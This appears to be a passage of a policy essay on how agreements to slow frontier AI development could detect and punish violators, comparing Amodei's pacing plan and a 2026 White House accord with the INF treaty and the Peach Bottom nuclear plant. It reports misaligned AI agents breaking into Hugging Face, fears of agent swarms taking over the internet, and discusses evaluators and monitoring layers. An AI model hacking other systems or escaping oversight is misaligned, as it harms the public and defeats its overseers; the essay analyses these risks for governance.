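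Just Security's article, written by people who had advised the bill's sponsors on the text, argues that its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, is more suspicious of the leading companies' requests for antitrust relief. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, he has argued that their calls for safety look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" companies set everyone's standards. His worry would apply more strongly to a right to boycott, because the companies that wrote the standards would also decide who had broken them.

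PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) records that the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. There appears to have been no further action, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

### Where an excluded developer could go

A developer that loses a partner may look for a less strict one. If a cloud company with strict conditions drops a careless developer, the developer may move its models to a provider that has weaker security and no interest in its tests. The first company then loses its influence over the developer. Threatening to withdraw may achieve more than withdrawing, but the threat is credible only if the company would carry it out.

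Some developers, such as xAI, would already lose little if other cloud providers and research partners excluded them. xAI's parent company has enough computing power to rent some to Anthropic, and it does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. xAI still needs chips and customers, though. If exclusion became a common punishment, other developers would have more reason to secure their own supplies, and the threat would weaken over time.

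An excluded company can get around a ban, as Chinese developers have done with American models. Banks's office cites reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of responses from leading American systems. A White House official has said that one company, Moonshot AI, distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Such copying does not reliably preserve the original's safeguards, and Chinese companies often release the results for anyone to download and alter. Yet the Forum director estimated that American models still led by four to six months, down from 12 to 18, so restricting access may slow a determined developer without stopping it.

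A partner can reduce these dangers by withholding less. A cloud company could keep running a careless developer's existing models but refuse it more computing power until it completed specified tests. The developer would grow more slowly than its rivals, and moving everything elsewhere might cost it more than doing the tests.

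## The 2026 plans to slow down together, and what a violator would face

A careless developer can replace one strict supplier, but an agreement among all its main rivals would be harder to escape. If every leading company slows down, none has to fear that careful work will leave it behind. But a joint slowdown also makes cheating more rewarding, because a company that secretly keeps its old speed pulls ahead of all the others. AI companies and governments discussed several plans for a joint slowdown in the autumn of 2026, and the value of these plans depends on what would happen to a participant that didn't slow down as agreed.

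### Amodei's three steps

The best-known plan comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By *pacing* he meant that companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He considered this urgent because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could act together. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

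His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer admits embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
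3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The second step needs the other companies to take part. It also needs government support, because antitrust law may forbid some of the agreements that would slow AI most. The Banks–Schiff bill is meant to remove that obstacle. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). In November, the business lobby was still debating whether companies needed one (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The third step is up to governments.

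In an earlier essay, Amodei called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody had a meaningful way to stop them. The new plan lets companies and democracies start slowing down without solving that problem, but it still gives any of them a reason to abandon the slower pace later.

### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI research done by AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit is meant to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems would take over the work of building their successors.

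By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that the company had also taken first steps towards following the whole framework voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time. Until it formalises them, rivals will find it hard to accuse Anthropic of breaking a limit. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish risk assessments, so the largest gap is in the last two principles. A company that restricts its own speed still needs a law or an agreement to restrict its competitors'.

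Amodei also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that moved faster than allowed and caused an accident could then face lawsuits from its victims as well as any penalty in the new law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability alone is not enough, because a developer's incentives don't match the public's.

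The investment firm Wedbush did not expect Amodei's letter to materially change Anthropic's revenue or its need for computing power in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). A binding limit on the pace of development would presumably affect at least one of these.

### Where the other companies stand

At first, agreement looked easy. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also agreed within hours, according to Trent's critical blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). On 21 September, OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to Mills.

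They agreed much less about who would set the pace. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), drawing partly on the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing common standards and outside evaluation. One idea was a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Musk supported a slower pace but was wary of letting the big AI companies lead rule-making through such a body.

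Meta and Nvidia were more reluctant. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought competition and legal liability already gave companies enough reason to build safe AI. He did not oppose independent evaluation but rejected a common speed and common rules for the whole industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI development speeds up, was cautious about a uniform slowdown. After meeting President Trump at the end of September, Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", and Zuckerberg called what they had just signed "a start", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

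Penalties for violators can't solve the problem Meta's position creates, because a company that never accepts a limit doesn't violate it by going faster. Developers that refused to sign likewise escaped punishment in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down while Meta did not, they would lose ground to a competitor that had made no commitment to them.

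### Whether the White House accord binds anyone

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the two-page text at length. The accord sets out four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and see that problems are fixed.

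The accord has no legal force of its own. The companies signed it voluntarily and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the industry should police itself. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump did promise to "nab" AI used for harm, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to do it. But those agencies deal with crimes and threats to national security, and skipping an audit is neither. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers.

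Other laws could give the promise some indirect force. A company that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might be accused of misleading the public, as California has accused OpenAI of doing over its testing. If a large developer copied the four layers into its safety framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them. Neither route needs the White House to act, but both depend on someone outside the company discovering the violation.

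Even a perfectly enforced accord would not slow anyone down, because none of its four layers limits how much computing power a company uses, how fast its models improve or how much research it hands over to AI. A signatory could double its pace without violating it. The signatories also declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so each makes promises about its own conduct and gains no right to act against the others. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They could agree on a common pace at those meetings, but only if Meta changed its mind first.

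### Catching, judging and punishing a violator

Amodei's summary of his three steps and the accord deal most fully with detection.

| | Amodei's summary of his plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who would notice a violation | Embedded evaluators | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who would rule on it | No body named | A committee of the company's own board oversees the findings |
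| What the violator would face | No penalty named | No penalty |
| Whether the others could speed up | Not addressed | They never agreed to slow down |

Embedded evaluators would see much more than rivals can today. They could notice forbidden work while a model was still in training, months before its release. Suppose each month gained is worth $50 million in profit, as in the earlier example of an early release. If evaluators have a 90% chance of catching a violation after one month, a penalty of about $56 million is enough to deter it. If rivals have a 50% chance of discovering it, and only when the model appears six months later, the penalty must be $600 million. But evaluators can't deter a company that loses nothing when caught, since it keeps the month it gained.

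They can also watch only the companies that let them in. Anthropic's commitment lets others see its restraint but doesn't help them detect a secret project at a competitor. The commitment may still be useful if a rival that sees Anthropic slow down does the same, as can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model of detection delays.

Internal teams are a weaker safeguard because managers can ignore them. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns, without success, about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. The accord's second layer would give such employees a clearer role, but they would still work for the executives whose schedule they were delaying.

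Judging whether a company has broken the agreement is harder than detecting what it has done, because someone has to define "too fast". An agreement could cap computing power, but a company with a more efficient method would improve its models faster than its rivals without breaking the cap. It could instead cap the models' abilities, but developers have struggled to tell even whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold. Under either cap, someone would have to decide borderline cases, and a competitor would be a poor choice.

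Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an independent assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might review controls it helped design, or accept an assignment too narrow to cover the main risks. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her objection does not depend on that. A company accused of exceeding the agreed pace can produce a favourable audit if nobody agrees on what a proper one is.

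A body modelled on FINRA could at least judge whether a developer had broken the rules. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. These threats work because American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. No law requires AI developers to join a similar body. If they set up a voluntary one and it expelled a violator, the violator would no longer be bound by its rules and could go on selling models as before.

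### How one violation could release everyone

Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Once one participant cheats, the others no longer have that assurance, and without a penalty they would have to decide whether to keep to the agreed pace.

Under its existing policy, Anthropic promises to delay while it has a significant lead, and to match its competitors if they all have strong safety measures. A violator that caught up would end the first promise, and its carelessness could end the second. OpenAI might invoke its own policy's clause on less careful rivals. Unless a joint agreement replaced these policies, one violation could bring back a somewhat restrained form of racing.

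An agreement could avoid this by setting the penalty in advance. It might require a violator to pause development for longer than the time it had gained, while the others continued at the agreed speed. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the pause has to last at least twice as long as the head start. The injured companies would have reason to insist on the pause because it would let them catch up without lowering their safeguards, and the violator could rejoin them afterwards. As with penance, the scheme fails if the violator refuses to stop, so a court or regulator would probably have to enforce it.

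### The 2023 scheme and OpenAI's pause

Three years earlier, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause certain work whenever a model failed. A developer that paused would notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all study the danger and resume only when safety had reached agreed thresholds.

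The paper describes four versions of the scheme, each relying on a different source of pressure:

| Version | What would make a developer pause |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure |
| Joint agreement | A collective promise to pause under certain conditions |
| Shared auditor | A promise to pause if any participant's model fails the auditor's tests |
| Legal requirement | The law |

Alaga and Schuett also say more than Amodei does in his summary about what triggers a pause, which in their plan is a failed test. That is a definite event, while companies would have to measure a "rate of unchecked progress" continuously. But a company that fails a test has to stop its own work, so it has a reason to make its tests easy to pass. The shared auditor reduces that temptation because developers no longer grade their own tests. It also protects competitors against false alarms, since they don't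 have to take a rival's word that a model is dangerous or safe. The state backs the pause only in the legal version, and Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a major obstacle to the agreements between companies.

OpenAI came close to testing the voluntary version in August 2026, when it paused some work after finding that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. Kanchwala reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training. That training was reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's own announcement was narrower and does not establish that the company stopped an entire large training run. In September, OpenAI delayed Astra's launch to strengthen the safeguards.

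Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI's finding would have signaled other developers to pause related work. None appears to have done so. In September Amodei still described the whole industry, including Anthropic, as accelerating. No rival had promised to stop, so none broke an agreement, but OpenAI bore the delay alone. It also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition and a White House anxious to stay ahead of China press them not to.

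### Should the industry police itself?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and threatens severe fines. Without that, he expects the evaluators' relationship with AI developers to be closer to the one Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm, had with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

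Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will eventually apply to work there. If they earn the same, he argues, the money will come from people invested in the company. He also cites the criticism that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR's investigation of OpenAI partly answers this objection, because its researchers relied on OpenAI for access and still published findings that embarrassed the company. But OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked with METR on it, for reasons the two sides dispute, and its remaining staff may now tell evaluators less. A shared body could make inspectors less financially dependent on the companies they inspect by charging every developer a fee and employing the inspectors itself.

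Amodei also agrees with Karpf more than the criticism implies. He wants governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and included them in his principles for legislation. Karpf replies that Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, and will revise its proposals if they get in its way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier promise to pause lends this some support. Anthropic also spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year before, according to iNews24. OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice what it had spent a year before. A law that the companies did not write would rely less on their good faith.

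### Can a company lead rivals that distrust it?

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, raised a different objection in a letter to old colleagues, which EconoTimes reported in December. Anthropic hopes to improve other companies' conduct by showing that careful work is possible, but Zarkesh wrote that a company can hardly lead others by example once it has alienated them. Zarkesh argued that competing developers need communication, trust and shared standards, and that an overly adversarial approach by Anthropic could sometimes make the whole field less safe.

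Amodei's theory relies only partly on goodwill. He also expects recruits, customers and the press to reward good practice, and a rival may copy Anthropic to keep its staff even if its executives dislike the company. These pressures could lead a rival to adopt a visible safeguard, but they are less likely to persuade it to delay a valuable model in the hope that Anthropic will do the same.

Distrust would do the most harm after an apparent violation. A company that already thinks Anthropic wants to hold it back will probably treat an accusation from Anthropic as a commercial attack, and may see Anthropic's next release as proof that the pace was never real. A neutral evaluator could reduce the trust needed, because rivals would only have to believe the evaluator. The regular meetings under the accord might also help, though the companies attending have very different ideas of what the meetings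 are for.

Anthropic has also restricted the use of its Claude Fable 5 model for developing frontier AI, saying it feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. If it relaxed the restriction for any company that could demonstrate such safeguards, competitors could earn better treatment, and the restriction would fall mainly on those that cut corners.

### Violators abroad

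Governments have begun to talk about common risks but have not settled how to deal with a state that breaks an agreement. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for cheating, but it would not punish a government that cheats.

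Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping American export controls on chips. The controls slow Chinese developers without making any model less safe, and they give American companies more room to be careful. Their weakness as a punishment is that they already apply, whether or not China keeps to a common pace. China would have more reason to comply if the United States eased some controls in return for verified restraint and restored them after a violation, but easing them would give up part of the lead that makes Amodei willing to slow down.

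Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made a harsher proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable any project that looks dangerous, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Successful sabotage would slow the offender, which racing would not do, and a state that feared losing its independence would have a strong reason to carry it out. But the victim might retaliate against other targets, and a state could misread the evidence and attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. Those measures might limit the damage, but a government would still have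 to judge, perhaps within weeks and from incomplete intelligence, whether stopping a rival's training run was worth risking a war.

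## Two precedents: the INF missile treaty and the Peach Bottom nuclear plant

Governments had to think about punishing violators long before anyone proposed to slow down AI. In January 1961, when people debating arms control worried mostly about how to catch cheats, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *Foreign Affairs* that "detecting violations is not enough". His article was titled "After Detection, What?", and Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, calls that the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

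Iklé had made the argument a year earlier in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960). He argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures that put that country where it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. At best, racing in response puts the injured country where it would have been without the agreement. That is a weak deterrent against a government that no longer wants the agreement, because such a government loses only the agreement and keeps its head start.

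In 2019, the United States responded to Russia's violation of the INF missile treaty by setting out to build the same kind of missile. Three decades earlier, American nuclear operators and their regulator had dealt with the badly run Peach Bottom power plant by pressuring only its owner.

### How the missile treaty ended

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

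American officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008. The US intelligence director explained how Russia disguised it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia first fired a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

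The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused it of violating the INF treaty. Some Americans wanted to retaliate by leaving the treaty. A 2014 article in the National Interest argued that this would harm the United States and its allies rather than punish Russia. It proposed better detecting and tracking cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would have made the illegal missile less useful while keeping the treaty in force.

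The administration kept talking to Russia. In November 2016 the two sides met in the treaty's dispute commission but made no progress. Russia apparently deployed the missile the following month.

In December 2017 the Trump administration increased the pressure on Russia by restricting exports to Novator and Titan-Barrikady, the Russian firms it held responsible for the missile, and by starting research on an American equivalent. The treaty permitted such research as long as nobody produced or flight-tested the missile. The administration promised to stop both measures if Russia returned to compliance. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov replied that America had been introducing sanctions for almost four years while Russia's economy and military might only increased, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Hits Russian Missile Designer With Export Restrictions Over Treaty Dispute*.

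On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. European leaders persuaded him to delay the formal notice and give Russia 60 more days. At a last meeting in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States insisted that Russia destroy it, because inspectors can't tell a missile's range by looking at it. When it gave notice in February, the White House (2019) counted more than 30 meetings over nearly six years. The treaty ended on 2 August.

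### Russia's side of the dispute

Russia first denied that the missile existed. After the United States published its name, Russia acknowledged the missile but said it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by using medium-range missiles as targets in defence tests, flying armed drones, and installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States denied all three charges.

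At the January meeting, Russia proposed that each side prove it was complying with the treaty. The United States would do so by showing that the Romanian launchers could not fire such missiles. American officials refused to link the two disputes. Even some NATO members had doubted the American evidence, and as late as October 2018 the alliance said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment".

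Six years after the treaty ended, evidence from the war in Ukraine supported the American accusation. A Ukrainian official said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukrainian prosecutors say one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres before it hit a house near Lviv and killed five people. The Jerusalem Post reports that independent analysts who examined photographs of debris thought it very probably came from the 9M729.

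### Did the threat to match change anything?

Nothing suggests that the threat to build a matching missile made Russia more compliant. Russia had fielded several battalions of the 9M729 by the end of 2018. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) cites a count of four battalions in 2019 and a possible fifth since. The American threat was credible, at least in the end, because the United States carried it out, and it failed to deter Russia for other reasons.

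One was delay, since Russia had finished testing its missile by 2015, while the United States planned its first test of an equivalent for August 2019. The Pentagon expected to need another 18 months to deploy a cruise missile and at least five years for a ballistic one. The United States could also put more missiles on ships and aircraft without leaving the treaty, so a land-based version would add only a limited amount to the threat Russia already faced.

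The United States had a second motive for leaving. China was never a party to the treaty and had deployed thousands of missiles of the kind the treaty banned, which Trump cited when he announced the withdrawal. Russia could therefore suspect that destroying every 9M729 would not keep the United States in the treaty, which gave it little reason to destroy them. Some American officials thought Russia was preparing to leave too, in which case the American withdrawal gave Russia what it wanted.

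Threatening to match Soviet missiles had worked better before the treaty existed. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer the Soviet Union negotiations at the same time. Its members thought Moscow would not bargain away its new SS-20 missiles unless it faced a similar threat. The American missiles began to arrive in 1983, and the 1987 treaty removed both sides' weapons. The Soviet Union gained from signing because the American missiles could reach its territory. In 2018 Russia would have had to destroy missiles it already had, and in effect admit to years of deception, in return for an American promise not to build similar ones.

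The INF treaty's success offers little support for racing a careless AI developer as a way to bargain with it. Both superpowers could dismantle their missiles once they had a deal, but a developer can't take back a powerful model it has released for anyone to download, and an accident might happen before the bargaining is over.

### What both sides could do afterwards

Without the treaty, Russia no longer had to disguise its tests, and the United States could test and deploy land-based missiles. NATO had said in June 2019 that it "will not mirror what Russia does" and had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The American programme was for missiles with conventional warheads.

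President Putin promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025. It cited the Typhon, an American land-based launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and that the US Army had taken to exercises in the Philippines and Australia. By then Putin had announced mass production of the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile the treaty would also have banned, and Germany had asked to buy Typhon launchers.

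European countries face much of the danger, as the careful third developer did in the earlier example. Both Russian missiles can reach their capitals, and several NATO members now want long-range weapons of their own. The end of the treaty is only part of the reason, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and a government prepared to do that might have broken any limits that remained. But once the treaty was gone, neither side could accuse the other of breaking it, and returning to the old limits would require a new agreement.

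### INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American companies that ran nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect its members' plants and rates them. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices had been before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The operators were hostages of each other because one more serious accident, at any plant, might turn the public and the government against all of them.

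Rees considers this self-regulation surprisingly successful. Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, was one of its hardest cases. The best record of the case is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

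INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant INPO's lowest rating. Pate wrote that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 he met privately with the chief executive to discuss an error with the reactor's control rods and the lack of training on similar errors at other plants. In October the inspectors found some improvement and raised the rating by one step.

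The regulator had little more success. The NRC had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 after staff broke operating rules, and in June 1986 it criticised management for failing to correct the causes of its problems. The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive that November, when INPO had been warning the company for almost two years.

In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the control room shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and one engineer was reportedly kept out of the area around the controls. The engineers complained to management without result, then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

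### The letter to the board

Closing the plant did not immediately change how the company was run. In August 1987 the company submitted a recovery plan that mainly blamed the operators. In October the NRC put off further review of the plan until the company better addressed the underlying causes. INPO, too, blamed senior management. Pate told the board's committee in August that the company's basic approach had not changed and probably would not. In September his inspectors put the plant back in the lowest category. When they presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were bringing him all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

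INPO also had trouble getting information. In December the company at first refused to let it see interviews from an internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company eventually let INPO's representative read a seven-inch stack of documents at its headquarters. Interviewees described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

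In his letter of 11 January, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that Philadelphia Electric had made scapegoats of them while nobody at headquarters had answered for the failure. INPO asked the company to send the letter to the NRC, to the other companies that owned shares of Peach Bottom, and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities it covers. The co-owners and the insurer stood to lose money if Philadelphia Electric did not improve, and the insurer already required access to INPO's reports as a condition of cover.

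Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned as president on 3 February, 23 days after Pate wrote it, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). In March the company appointed a new president, who later became chief executive, and a new head of nuclear operations and a new vice president for the plant. It submitted a revised plan in April. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) attributes the improvement to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations" and reports new managers at every level from the shifts to the top.

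The NRC raised the plant's rating for engineering but lowered it for security, where performance kept getting worse even after the company knew about the problem. In August 1988 it fined Philadelphia Electric again, the largest penalty it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC 1988). The first reactor restarted in April 1989, after two years out of service, and the second later that year.

The NRC and INPO were pressing the company at the same time, so it is hard to divide the credit. But INPO's private warnings and the NRC's fines had achieved little before the shutdown. Afterward, the company could not restart its reactors until it satisfied the NRC, and INPO could tell the company's board, partners and insurer why it was failing to do so. None of this pressure required another plant to run less safely. As in the study of workplace press releases, exposure mattered most where somebody could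 act on it.

### What AI developers have and what they lack

AI developers are starting to be inspected, and an accident at one could do some harm to the others. But no regulator can shut them down on its own authority, and they compete for the same customers.

INPO had inspected Peach Bottom four times by January 1985 and could show the company which faults kept coming back. The nearest equivalent in AI is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has only just begun to use, and no evaluator has that kind of record for several developers. The experience of the General Electric engineers shows how such arrangements can fail. The company had hired them and its managers could ignore them, so their knowledge made a difference only when they took it to an agency that could shut the reactors. An evaluator ignored by an AI developer has no comparable agency to turn to.

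The power to close a plant is probably the most important difference. A shutdown grows more expensive every month, so Philadelphia Electric had a reason to satisfy the NRC quickly, and the shutdown ended when the company did so. California can seek fines or a court order against an AI developer, but only through a lawsuit. Philadelphia Electric also had a board committee like the ones the White House accord relies on, and that committee heard INPO's conclusions in August 1987. The company's senior managers were still in charge at the end of the year, even though both reactors were shut.

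AI developers share some of the danger, since a disaster at one could cause direct harm and bring strict regulation for all. The nuclear operators had stronger reasons to take their shared danger seriously. They had watched Three Mile Island damage the whole industry, and their common insurer would make them help pay for an accident at another company's plant. AI developers appear to have no such insurer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and a competitor might reasonably have expected to win customers. A mutual insurer that required evaluators' reports would give developers a financial reason to care about one another's safeguards, though it could not cover the largest disasters they fear.

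Competition is harder to remedy. American utilities in the 1980s generally sold electricity in separate territories, so closing Peach Bottom did not hand its customers to the companies that criticised it. INPO could bring executives from two other utilities on a visit to Philadelphia Electric, and a panel of five people from the industry advised on its recovery, because few people could suspect them of wanting its business. If Anthropic's executives inspected OpenAI, they would see valuable secrets and would gain from a damaging verdict, and OpenAI's staff would have good reason to tell them as little as possible. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own inspectors and could rely far less on help from other companies in the industry.
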